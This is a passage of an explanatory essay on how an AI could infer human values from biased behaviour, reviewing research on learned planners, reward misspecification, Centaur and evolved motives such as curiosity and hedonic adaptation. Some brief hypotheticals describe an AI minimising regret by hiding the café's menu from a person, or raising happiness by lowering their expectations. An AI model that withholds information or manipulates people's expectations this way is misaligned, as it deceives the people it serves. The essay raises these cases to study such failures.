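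Trusting these answers is also a normative assumption, but it is more plausible than trusting every expression of regret, because people tend to judge more carefully when they are calm and can compare several cases. They might still answer to please the questioner, or repeat the mistake that caused the original regret.

Armstrong also mentions looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. These might show whether the person with the unwanted present is hiding disappointment, but not whether a regret is justified, since someone can feel real anguish over a good decision that turned out badly.

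He adds that the AI needs other assumptions to balance this one, or it will simply try to minimise regret. An AI with that aim could keep the lunch-goer from ever hearing about the café's menu, which would leave them with nothing to regret but without the lunch they prefer.

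## Learning biases from data, and the cost of a wrong model of the person

A designer can only write down the biases they know about. If the lunch-goer has a bias that no psychologist has described, an AI using a hand-written model of impatience or false beliefs will misinterpret their lunch choices. The AI could instead learn the planner (the process that turns rewards into actions) from examples of behaviour. Shah and colleagues tested whether this is feasible.

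### A planner that a program can learn

Their planner is a neural network that takes a map of the environment and a reward function, and outputs the probability of each action in each state. It is a value iteration network, which copies a standard method for finding optimal policies by repeatedly updating the value of each state from the values of neighbouring states. The network's weights control these updates, so different weights can produce different biases, such as giving distant rewards too little importance.

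The network is differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change to any of its numbers would affect its output. The program can therefore adjust the planner until the predicted actions match the person's if the rewards are known, or adjust the rewards if the planner is known. It can also adjust both at once, but many planner-reward pairs fit equally well, which is the problem identified by the impossibility theorem.

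Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the person plans in the same way in similar environments, so one network has to explain all their behaviour. This is a strong assumption, since people may have different habits for different tasks, and it still doesn't exclude someone who always aims for the worst outcome. They combine it with one of two others:

- **Some known rewards.** The AI knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. It learns the planner from those, then holds the planner fixed and infers the rewards in the rest.
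- **Near-optimal choice.** The AI knows none of the rewards but assumes that the person plans fairly well. It first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person.

The second method starts near optimal planning but isn't constrained to stay there. Shah told AXRP that this was the first approach he thought of, and agreed that penalizing moves away from the optimal planner might have been easier to control.

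### What the learned planners recovered

The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were impatient, in either the naive or the sophisticated way. Others planned only a short way ahead, or were over- or underconfident about whether their moves would succeed. The rest were unbiased. Each of these six types had one version that made random errors and one that didn't, making 12 kinds of person. The AI saw 8,000 examples from each kind, and the known-rewards method had the rewards for 7,000 of them.

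Shah and colleagues scored an inferred reward function by planning perfectly with it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The table shows the average of their figures for each kind of person.

| The AI's model of the person | Without random errors | With random errors | All 12 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal choice | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to assume the Boltzmann model | 75% | 85% | 80% |
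| Learned, with some known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner gave the best average scores, but for people without random errors it was no better than assuming optimal choice. Much of its advantage came from not having to know in advance whether a person made random errors. Learning a bias helped most clearly with impatient people who also made random errors, for whom the known-rewards method scored almost 99% and the Boltzmann assumption about 76%.

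The last row shows results for the exact calculation, which did not learn anyone's bias. It still beat both learned planners for every kind of person without random errors, because the network's approximations hurt the results more than its flexibility helped. But the exact calculation failed badly for most people who made random errors, so it isn't a good general solution either.

Shah explained in the interview that doing well in these grids depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. An AI could do that while badly misjudging the other squares, so a wrong model of a person may distort the AI's estimate of their values more than these percentages suggest.

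### Shah's later view

Shah expected known rewards to help a lot, because they give the AI a reliable basis for learning the bias. They did for two kinds of person, but made results slightly worse for a couple of others. He also acknowledged that many human errors come from misunderstanding the world, a kind of error this planner represents poorly.

By the time of the interview he mostly agreed that the Boltzmann model was a reasonable default, since it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher probability. He was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning artificial general intelligence. He was more hopeful about an assistant that reads up on a task, asks the people affected what they want and checks its plans with the user. It would still have to allow for human biases, but it would get only a small part of its evidence from watching behaviour.

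That assessment seems fair. The method needed thousands of examples from simulated people who each had one stable bias, and nobody has data on 7,000 real lunch choices for which they know exactly what the person wanted.

### Models trained on millions of human choices

More recent work uses much more human data, though most of it aims to predict behaviour rather than infer rewards. Binz and colleagues introduced the best-known model in *Centaur* (2024), and published it in *Nature* in 2025. They took Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychological experiments, covering more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than existing cognitive models did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed an experiment's story or structure,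 and in some entirely new domains.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models whose training data also includes social surveys, behavioural science papers and social media posts.

This data gives an AI evidence about real mistakes, including ones that nobody has named. But Centaur has no separate part for what a person wants and no setting for how impatient they are, so an AI can't separate the person's impatience from what they want. Researchers have therefore used Centaur to improve models that people can read, revising a simple model of one task until it predicts almost as well as Centaur (*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, 2026). A system called GeCCo has a language model write cognitive models as short programs. According to *Small Foundation Models*, these matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best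 handcrafted models. Such programs are probably more useful for inferring values, because they can have an explicit number for impatience or forgetting.

Critics question whether Centaur models people's thinking at all. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that it predicts how a story about an experiment continues, which is a different task from taking part in the experiment. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) had Centaur make its own choices in three tasks from its training. In one of them, people explore unfamiliar options more when they have many turns left to use what they learn. Centaur did not, although it predicted people's choices in that task well. It probably predicted well because it was given each person's real earlier choices at every step, and could follow them without a good model of how the person made them.

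### Language models expect too much rationality

A different problem with ordinary language models is that they model people as highly rational decision-makers, according to a 2024 finding by Liu and colleagues reported in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025). *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) similarly found that when language models played the participants in business experiments, their stock orders and forecasts were, on average, closer to the best possible ones than people's were.

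In one forecasting experiment, language models reacted less than people to the latest figure, which made them more rational than people in a stable market and less rational in an unstable one. The researchers measured the reaction on a scale where 0 means ignoring the latest figure. In the stable market, the ideal reaction was 0 and people's was 0.59. In the unstable market, the ideal was 0.94 and people's was 0.89.

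*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that, without other instructions, language models that reason before answering consistently maximise expected gains when choosing for themselves. This doesn't show what they expect people to choose, but their own choices would be a poor guide if they put themselves in the lunch-goer's place.

An AI that expects people to be more rational than they are will read too much into each doughnut lunch, much as it would if β were set too high. Training on human choices should reduce this error, but the AI would still have to decide which choices were mistakes.

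### Why better prediction does not separate reward from bias

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each planner and its inferred rewards predicted behaviour on new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. These are the results for people who chose optimally:

| Planner | Actions predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with neither assumption | 72% | 3% |
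| Learned, starting near optimal | 64% | 89% |
| Exact calculation | 26% | 98% |

The worst predictor was the best at finding out what people wanted, while the best predictor was almost useless for it. All the accuracies are fairly low, partly because several moves are often equally good. When a network learns the planner and the rewards together, with nothing to tie them to their usual meanings, it can give the rewards arbitrary meanings, such as −5 for "go here", as long as the planner uses them the same way. The two then predict well together, but the rewards are meaningless with any other planner.

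Even matching human biases doesn't show that a model has the right explanation for them. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) looked at tasks in which people learn about options by trying them. Overall, language models chose each option about as often as people did, but for a different reason: they relied heavily on the latest results. Anyone who assumed that people choose for the same reason would correct human choices for the wrong cause.

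Data can help if it includes what people wanted. In an experiment that pays people for points, the researchers have a good idea of the reward, so its records could serve as the tasks with known rewards in Shah and colleagues' method. The AXRP interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested paying in lottery tickets, because two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much, whereas a second $100 may be worth less to someone than the first. But this assumes that people weigh probabilities correctly, and according to prospect theory they don't.

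Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that to check an inferred reward against a real person's, researchers must first find out what that person wants. If they do this with a wrong theory of human bias, their check will contain the same mistake. Chan and colleagues used simulated people for this reason.

### How a tiny error can reverse the conclusion

No model of a person will ever be perfect, so it matters how much harm a small error can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error by how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. For a single choice, this divergence is

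divergence = sum over actions of P_true(action) × ln(P_true(action) / P_model(action))

It is zero when the model is exactly right.

Their first result is discouraging, because it shows that an AI with a nearly correct model of a person can infer the opposite of what they like. Suppose someone dislikes sugar in their coffee but has a strange weakness for exactly 7.3142 grams. An AI that can measure the amount exactly sees them add 7.3142 grams and infers that they like sweet coffee, even though its model was wrong about only a tiny fraction of the possible amounts.

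Hong and colleagues prove that, if actions vary continuously, an example like this exists for any assumed model, any set of observations and any level of accuracy short of zero divergence. They say the squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half of the maximum possible. Their argument seems to guarantee only a quarter, because the AI's estimate might lie in the middle of the range of possible rewards. The difference hardly matters, because the error has no limit in either case if the possible rewards have none.

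The example is contrived, as they acknowledge. The person's weakness has to match exactly what the AI happened to see, and it has to cover such a narrow range of amounts that the person would hardly ever choose one within it, despite preferring those amounts to any others.

### When the error stays in proportion

Their second result excludes such cases by averaging over the data that a person would typically produce. Under two conditions,

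average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

One assumption Hong and colleagues make is that the data would single out the true reward if the model of the person were right. This is often false, because several rewards can fit the same behaviour even when the AI knows how the person turns rewards into actions. They assume it so that they can study only the errors that a wrong model causes.

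The other condition is called strong log-concavity. As the reward changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must have a single peak and curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Most behaviour seems to fit this. An exception is a small maze, described by Hong and colleagues, in which going up is the best move when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

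The lunches show what the bound means in practice. Suppose that walking on to the café is worth 2 more than stopping, so the true gap is −2, and that the AI assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The model then predicts doughnuts on 12% of days. If the AI considers only gaps between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105. With plenty of data, it would reach these conclusions:

| Days with doughnuts | Divergence | Inferred gap | Squared error | Upper bound |
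|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.004 | −1.73 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 0.12 | −0.85 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 1.23 | 1.39 | 11.5 | 23 |

The bound is useful when a person differs only slightly from the model, and the AI still gets that person's preference right. It is useless for the actual lunch-goer, who has doughnuts 80% of the time, because the squared error in this range can't exceed 16 anyway. Since the bound is on the squared error, halving the guaranteed error requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

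Hong and colleagues work out how the divergence depends on particular biases. For a person who discounts the future more steeply than the AI assumes, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (difference in discount factors) / ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor))

With two actions, rewards of up to 10, an assumed factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, this comes to 200, far above any divergence in the table. So the formula shows that a smaller bias has a smaller worst case, but not that the harm will be small.

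### Testing the proportion

The experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. In three small grid worlds, simulated people could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a dangerous route to a goal, and the AI had to infer what the goal was worth. The people were either short-sighted or overestimated their control over their movements. The reward error grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally. Hong and colleagues found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There the AI had to infer the pad's location from the actions of simulated players who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning the game.

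Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players, then gave the AI a series of models ranging from near-optimal play to the imitation. The reward error fell steadily as the model came closer to the imitation.

This supports the idea that better models give better inferences, but the test conditions were favourable. Each model in the series was a mixture of the starting model and the correct one, so each step moved straight towards the correct model. A designer who adds one bias to a model but leaves out another can't be sure of getting closer to it. The reward to be inferred was also a single number, the position of the pad, which the researchers already knew.

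### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which wrong models of a person still let an AI with unlimited data infer the right reward. They count an inferred reward as right if it is equivalent to the true one, which can mean that the two have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

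Their central result is that an error is harmless exactly when the person behaves as the assumed planner would if it were given an equivalent reward. In symbols, if f is the assumed planner and g is the real one, then

g(R) = f(t(R))

where t is some change that always turns a reward into an equivalent one. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

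- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- paying some reward earlier and taking it back later, so that the total changes by the same amount whatever the person does
- changing the rewards for the possible results of an action while keeping their average the same

A wrong β is therefore harmless in this sense, because it only rescales the rewards the AI infers. This result doesn't cover cases where data is scarce or where the AI combines several kinds of feedback, and a wrong β does harm in both.

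The criterion also shows why the lunches mislead an AI that assumes the Boltzmann model. The model always makes the best action the most likely one, and equivalent rewards have the same best actions. So assuming the model can be harmless only if the person chooses the best action most often in every situation. A careless person can meet this condition, but someone who gives in to temptation on eight days out of ten can't, however many lunches the AI sees.

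This test is pass or fail, so a model that is wrong in one unimportant situation fails just as one that is wrong everywhere does. Skalse and Abate addressed the question of degree in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

### When a bias reveals more than good judgement would

Chan and colleagues found that an AI can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, if it models the bias correctly.

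Suppose the café lunch is worth 10, and the AI wants to know whether doughnuts are worth 6 or 2. The café is one step away from the door of the doughnut shop, and we ignore the effort of walking. An optimal person with a discount factor of 0.9 values the café at 9 from that door. An impatient person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 values it at 5.

| Value of doughnuts | Optimal person | Impatient person |
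|---|---|---|
| 6 | Café | Doughnuts |
| 2 | Café | Café |

The optimal person goes to the café either way, so the AI can't learn from their choice which value is right. It can learn this from the impatient person's choice, but only if it knows about the impatience. If it assumed that this person was optimal and saw them stop, it would conclude that doughnuts were worth more than 9.

The advantage depends on which rewards the AI is trying to tell apart. If doughnuts were worth either 7 or 9.5, the impatient person would stop in both cases, and only the optimal person's choice would be informative.

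Random errors can be informative too, since people make fewer of them when more is at stake. Chan and colleagues prove that enough choices by someone who follows the Boltzmann model can reveal exactly how much an option is worth, in cases where an optimal person's choices reveal nothing about it.

They also compared biased and optimal people in 20 randomly generated environments, with 64 possible reward functions and eight kinds of bias. For every kind except one based on prospect theory, the AI learned more from the biased person than from the optimal one at one or more strengths of the bias. This is partly because they tried many strengths. Extreme biases often made inference worse.

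They then simulated a driver merging into another lane. The AI had to work out which of four weights the driver gave to keeping up speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four weights led to similar driving and the AI learned almost nothing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a heavy weight on speed made the driver leave the road to overtake. Watching the short-sighted driver gave the AI about as much information as ruling out two of the four weights.

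### The cost of ignoring the bias

Chan and colleagues also had the AI assume the Boltzmann model when the simulated person had a systematic bias. The AI's inferences were often so poor that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its starting beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they never consider a larger one further away. The AI concludes that the nearby reward must be nearly as good as the larger one.

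Some of this damage may come from Chan and colleagues fixing β at 10. Ghosal and colleagues found that setting β too high does far more harm than setting it too low. A lower value might therefore have prevented the worst results, but the AI would then have learned less from everyone.

The AI often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength. It also did better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, such as when it assumed that a person who looks only a few steps ahead was discounting the future steeply. For the lunch-goer, a rough model of impatience could be much better than none, as long as impatience is the reason they stop.

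## How natural selection shapes motivation, and what that tells a value learner

The lunch-goer's weakness for doughnuts probably evolved because sugar and fat were scarce for most of human evolution, so people who ate as much of them as they could find were more likely to survive a famine. An AI could use this history to predict certain motives and biases before observing a person's choices. But it would first need a model of how natural selection produces motives, because most people don't simply want as many descendants as possible.

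### Why people want food rather than descendants

Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet people care a lot about food, sex and safety, which matter to selection only as means to that end. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) explains why with a simple example. A person has to commit to one of two options. Option A brings one child with probability 1/3 and two children with probability 2/3, while option B has the opposite odds. The person can try each option once, then commits to whichever produced more children, or tosses a coin if there was a tie.

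The person who experiments chooses A only two times in three, because one trial is weak evidence. Someone born with a preference for A always chooses it, and has 1.67 children on average after committing, compared with 1.56 for the person who experiments. If every child has one parent and inherits that parent's way of choosing, the line with the inborn preference will be about four times as large as the other after 20 generations.

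Hunger, fear and affection work like the inborn preference. A person who had to learn what to eat by counting their surviving children would never have enough data, but hunger and taste provide feedback within minutes. Fear keeps people away from cliffs even if they have never fallen. Affection makes parents look after a baby decades before any grandchildren are born.

People inherit a liking for a varied diet and work out for themselves how to get one. Selection could instead have produced fixed instructions for every situation, but these would have been based on the experience of past generations, which doesn't include where this year's fruit is growing. Robson and Robalino compare natural selection to the owner of a firm who sets a manager's incentives and leaves the daily decisions to the manager, who knows more about local conditions.

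The argument depends on people not fully understanding cause and effect. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels concluded that someone who did would leave more descendants by aiming for descendants directly.

Curiosity seems to be inborn, like hunger, but it is harder to explain because exploring often brings nothing useful. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger, or from things that people and animals have learned to associate with meeting those needs. A rat would then explore because exploring has led to food before. Singh, Lewis and colleagues review the evidence against this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to explore. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Children explore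 soon after birth, before they could have learned that it helps meet their needs. The appeal of exploring also doesn't fade when no food follows, as a learned association with food would.

### The optimal reward function

Singh and colleagues turn this into a formal problem, building on a framework that three of them introduced in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They imagine a learner that tries to maximise its reward over a lifetime, in an environment drawn at random from some set. A fitness function F gives each complete life a score, such as the number of offspring. The optimal reward function is

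R\* = the R that maximises the average of F(life of a learner that pursues R)

where the average covers all the environments and everything that might happen in them. The learner never pursues F itself. It pursues R, and selection favours the R that leads to the highest F.

One possible R rewards fitness as it occurs, for instance by giving one unit of reward for each child. The optimal reward function can't do worse than this R, because the search includes it. Singh and colleagues wanted to know when the optimal function does better.

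In one experiment, a simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps in a small maze with three dead-end corridors. There was always a worm at the end of one corridor. When the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird's fitness was the number of worms it ate. It could plan as far ahead as necessary, but it could see a worm only when standing on it, and it couldn't keep track of which corridors it had already checked.

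The bird's reward for taking an action in a given place was

reward = a × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since it last took that action in that place. The second term rewards doing something it hasn't done recently. Singh and colleagues searched for the values of a and b that made the bird fittest.

| Reward function | a | b | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
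|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only eating | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Rewards nothing, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate almost none, because its map of the maze predicted food wherever it had eaten before, and so it got stuck. The best reward function put far more weight on novelty than on food, which made the bird search the corridors systematically.

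An AI would misread the successful bird if it assumed that the bird wanted only worms. The problem is clearer in another of their experiments, in which simulated animals lived with two boxes that held no food for the first half of their lives. The best reward function made opening a box slightly more rewarding than other things a hungry animal could do, so the animals kept opening the empty boxes and already knew their way around when the food arrived. An observer who saw only the first half of their lives would have thought they were wasting their time.

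### Motives that make up for limited abilities

The bird needed curiosity because of its poor memory. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how the need for curiosity depends on a learner's abilities. They used the same maze but let the bird see the worm and limited how many steps ahead it could plan. Planning eight steps ahead was enough to reach the worm from anywhere.

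A reward for novelty made no difference to a bird that could plan eight steps ahead, since rewarding worms alone already led to the best behaviour. It also made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, because that bird moved at random whatever the rewards were. The novelty reward helped most at planning depths in between. At some depths, a bird with it did at least as well as one that was rewarded only for worms and could plan two steps further. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this pattern is general, and that a learner without limits would never need a reward function different from its designer's goal.

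People are somewhere in between, so their motives have probably also evolved to suit their limits. This makes it harder to separate the reward function from the planner. Suppose an AI correctly inferred the bird's love of novelty, then gave it a perfect memory and helped it maximise the same rewards. The bird would probably spend its time looking for novelty and eat fewer worms than a bird with a perfect memory that wanted only worms. Its fitness would suffer, but it isn't obvious that the bird would be worse off. That depends on whether we treat curiosity as part of how the bird finds food or as something it values for its own sake, and the bird's behaviour is the same on both views.

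### Why pleasure is relative

The economists Rayo and Becker (2005) use a similar approach in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* to explain why people get used to good fortune. They treat happiness as a measuring instrument that people use to compare their options. They assume that it can register only a limited range of values, because a brain is finite, and that it can't register very small differences.

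Suppose a forager is choosing between two groves that yield 10 and 12 pieces of fruit a day on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Happiness runs from 0 to 1, and the forager can't detect differences in expected happiness smaller than 0.05. If happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 pieces, the groves would differ by only 0.02 and the forager couldn't tell which was better. If happiness instead jumped from 0 to 1 at 11 pieces, the better grove would bring happiness on 69% of days and the worse one on 31%, a difference of 0.38.

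Rayo and Becker prove that a single jump like this is the best design under their assumptions, if it is in the right place. In a good season, when the groves yield 30 and 32 pieces, a jump at 11 would make the forager happy every day in either grove, so the jump would have to move to 31. The best reference point therefore follows what the forager can expect to achieve. The forager's own past harvests raise it, which is why success stops feeling special. Their neighbours' present harvests also raise it, because they show what is possible this season. Their neighbours' past harvests lower it, so a lasting improvement in a neighbour's fortunes becomes less painful with time.

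Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, similarly concludes that felt value should rise most steeply where people choose often and mistakes do the most damage to fitness. Robson and Robalino add that signals in the brain are always noisy, which is another reason for felt value to adapt. They think this adaptation helps explain the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but countries don't seem to become much happier as they grow richer.

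If these models are right, an AI that uses happiness as a direct measure of value will make mistakes. The forager is happy with 12 pieces of fruit in a poor season and unhappy with 30 in a good one, so the AI would conclude that 12 is better than 30. It could also make the lunch-goer happier by leading them to expect terrible lunches. A safer method is to compare feelings only between occasions when the person's expectations were the same. What people expect to enjoy may also be a poor guide to value, because they may not foresee that their pleasure will fade. Selection could even favour this mistake if it keeps them striving.

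### Impatience as a response to danger

Evolutionary models can also explain some biases as good solutions to the problems that people's ancestors faced. In a growing population, a child born later makes up a smaller share of the next generation, and a parent who waits may die first. Robson and Robalino derive discounting from these two facts. If the population grows by 1% a year and 2% of adults die each year, a child should count for about 3% less with each year of delay. But this discount rate is constant, so it can't explain why someone would change their mind as a reward gets closer.

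In 1998 Peter Sozou showed how danger could produce the hyperbolic formula instead. Suppose a reward may disappear before the person can collect it, because fruit rots or a rival takes it. If the danger h is constant and known, the reward lasts until time t with probability exp(−ht), which is again discounting at a constant rate. But suppose the person doesn't know h, and their uncertainty about it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of k. They then have to average over every possible danger:

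P(reward lasts until t) = ∫ exp(−ht) × (1/k) exp(−h/k) dh = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. This is exactly the hyperbolic discount curve. It flattens out because a reward that has lasted a long time is probably one that was never in much danger, so an extra day of waiting adds little risk.

With k = 0.2 per day, a person would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only 110/1.2 = $92 to them today. That same day, they would also choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. Both choices are sensible for someone who doesn't know how safe the money is.

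The formula doesn't explain why a person would change their mind on the thirtieth day. By then the money has been safe for 30 days, which is good evidence that the danger is small. Bayes' rule lowers the expected danger from k to k/(1 + 30k), or about 0.03 per day. Tomorrow's $110 is now worth $107, so the person should wait, as they originally intended. The same applies to the impatient lunch-goer whose k was 1. At the door of the doughnut shop, after three steps without mishap, they should value the café at 8 instead of 5 and keep walking.

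A real reversal therefore needs a further cause. People may inherit a discount curve suited to the average danger their ancestors faced, and apply it afresh to each choice without learning from the delay. Netzer offers another possible explanation, deriving conflicting short-run and long-run interests from the way felt value adapts. The cause affects whether an AI should treat impatience as a mistake. A person who takes the $100 because they doubt that the $110 will arrive is making a reasonable choice. An AI could test for this by guaranteeing the later payment. If the person becomes patient, they were worried about the risk. If they don't, the discounting has some other source.

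### Caution and desperation near ruin

Prospect theory describes people as loss-averse and more willing to gamble when facing losses than when facing gains. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, shows that similar behaviour can be optimal for someone who has neither bias, if they are close to an irreversible catastrophe such as death or bankruptcy.

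In Chen's model, a person has a stock of resources, and everything ends if it falls to zero. Each unit gained or lost counts equally, and the person discounts the future at a constant rate. In one example, a safe action adds 1 unit. A risky action has a 65% chance of adding 24 units and otherwise loses 30, for an average gain of 5.1. A person with 20 units who takes the risky action has a 35% chance of ruin. The best policy is to take the safe action until the stock reaches 30, then switch to the risky one.

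The best policy reverses when conditions are getting worse. Suppose the safe action loses 16 units. The risky action gains 30 with a probability of 40% and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. The safe action loses slightly less on average, but it would certainly ruin a person with 10 units at the next step, while the gamble gives them a 40% chance of reaching 40 units. The person should gamble, even though this can only postpone ruin. Chen tested 69 versions of this declining world, and gambling near ruin was best in all of them.

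Chen also calculates how much more a loss changes the person's prospects than a gain does. In a growing world, far from the catastrophe, this ratio settles at

λ = (z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z)

where r is the size of the loss divided by the size of the gain. The number z is between 0 and 1 and solves β[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1, where p is the probability of winning and β is now the discount factor. In the growing example β is 0.95, which gives a λ of about 2.23, very close to Kahneman and Tversky's 2.25. If gains and losses were the same size, λ would still be 2.14, so most of the effect comes from the catastrophe.

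The match is less impressive than it looks because λ measures something different in Chen's model. In prospect theory, a person with a λ of 2.25 turns down many gambles that are favourable on average, whereas in Chen's model a person with a λ of 2.23 who is far from ruin always accepts the favourable gamble. The model produces caution only near ruin, and Chen doesn't claim that it explains how people behave.

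It does show that an AI can mistake good judgement for bias. If the AI knows the payoffs of each gamble but not how close the person is to ruin, it will see them choose an average gain of 1 over one of 5.1 and conclude that they are loss averse. It could then bankrupt them by "correcting" this. In the experiment with the towers of cups, however, nobody risked ruin. If people were cautious there because their ancestors often lived close to starvation, their caution was misplaced.

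Selection can also make the same odds more or less attractive depending on whether others share the risk. Suppose each parent has either one child or three, with equal chances. If every parent's luck is independent, the population doubles each generation, so it quadruples over two. If all parents have good or bad luck together, one good generation and one bad one only triple it. Robson and Robalino therefore expect people to dislike shared risks more than private ones, and report that Ryan Oprea and Robalino found such a difference in the laboratory in 2024. An AI that recorded only each person's own odds would treat these choices as inconsistent.

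### Drives that defend a set point

The models so far explain why certain motives might evolve. Experiments on the brain and behaviour show how some of these motives work, and the results are a problem for an AI that assumes each person has one fixed reward function.

The body keeps its temperature, water and energy close to certain levels, known as set points. Hull's theory, in modern form, says that an action is rewarding if it brings the body closer to a set point. A simple version is

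drive = (set point − current level)²

reward = drive before the action − drive after it

Suppose a doughnut adds 3 units of energy. For someone who is 3 units short, the reward is 9 − 0 = 9. For someone who is only 1 unit short, the doughnut overshoots by 2, so the reward is 1 − 4 = −3. An AI that gave doughnuts a single fixed value would see this person choose them on some days and refuse them on others. It would probably attribute the difference to random error, even though the choices depend on how short of energy the person is each day.

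In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge showed that such values can change suddenly. They trained rats to expect a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea whenever a lever appeared, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. They then gave the rats injections that left their bodies short of salt, a state the animals had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although they hadn't tasted the salt since the injections. An AI that had learned from their past behaviour that they disliked the lever would have predicted that they would keep avoiding it.

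An AI can account for changing appetites by treating bodily state as part of the situation, so that the reward function values a doughnut separately when the person is hungry and when they are full. But it then has to estimate hunger, which it can't observe directly. Set points also don't explain everything people and animals want. As Singh and colleagues point out, animals that aren't hungry still prefer some foods to others, and will work hard for electrical brain stimulation that meets no bodily need.

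### Habit beside planning

People and animals also do things out of habit, without considering whether they still want the result. Christopher Adams showed this in 1982 with rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. After training, he made some of the rats ill when they ate the pellets, so that they no longer wanted them. He then gave the rats the lever again, without any pellets. Among those that had been made ill, rats that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed the lever much less than rats that still liked sugar, but rats that had earned 500 pressed it about as often.

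David Neal and colleagues found something similar in a cinema in 2011. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of it when it was a week old as when it was fresh, though they said they disliked the stale popcorn. When they had to eat with their non-dominant hand, they ate less of the stale popcorn. But habits are harder to create in a laboratory. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to produce them in people through extra training had failed.

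If the lunch-goer stops for doughnuts out of habit, their choices reflect what they used to enjoy. A value learner that assumes they choose based on present rewards will become more confident with every lunch that they want doughnuts, though the later lunches add almost no information about what they want now. It should give more weight to what they do when something interrupts the routine, such as roadworks that send them down another street.

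### Wanting without liking

Wanting something and enjoying it depend on partly separate brain systems, which is the most serious problem for a single reward function. In 1989 Berridge and colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube-feeding. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips just as healthy rats do, so they still seemed to like sugar even though they no longer wanted it.

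Berridge and Elliot Valenstein produced the opposite effect in 1991. When they electrically stimulated part of rats' brains, the rats ate far more than usual but showed no more signs of enjoying the food. Berridge calls the motivational pull "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from a considered desire. He and Terry Robinson think it explains why people with addictions may crave a drug more and more without enjoying it any more than they used to.

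Part of the gap could come from ordinary learning. *Reward Function Design* explains that many AI systems choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, a person could pursue something because they have learned to expect pleasure that it no longer brings. But the salt experiment shows that a stored estimate can't be the whole explanation, because the rats began to want the lever before they had any new experience to learn from.

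An AI that watches a person's choices mainly measures wanting, while one that studies faces or asks people how they feel mainly measures liking. If the lunch-goer craves doughnuts but enjoys café lunches more, the two methods will produce different reward functions, and more data of either kind will not remove the difference. The lunch-goer's considered judgement about lunch could differ from both what they crave and what they enjoy, and models of inner conflict try to represent all three together.

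### Three uses for a value learner

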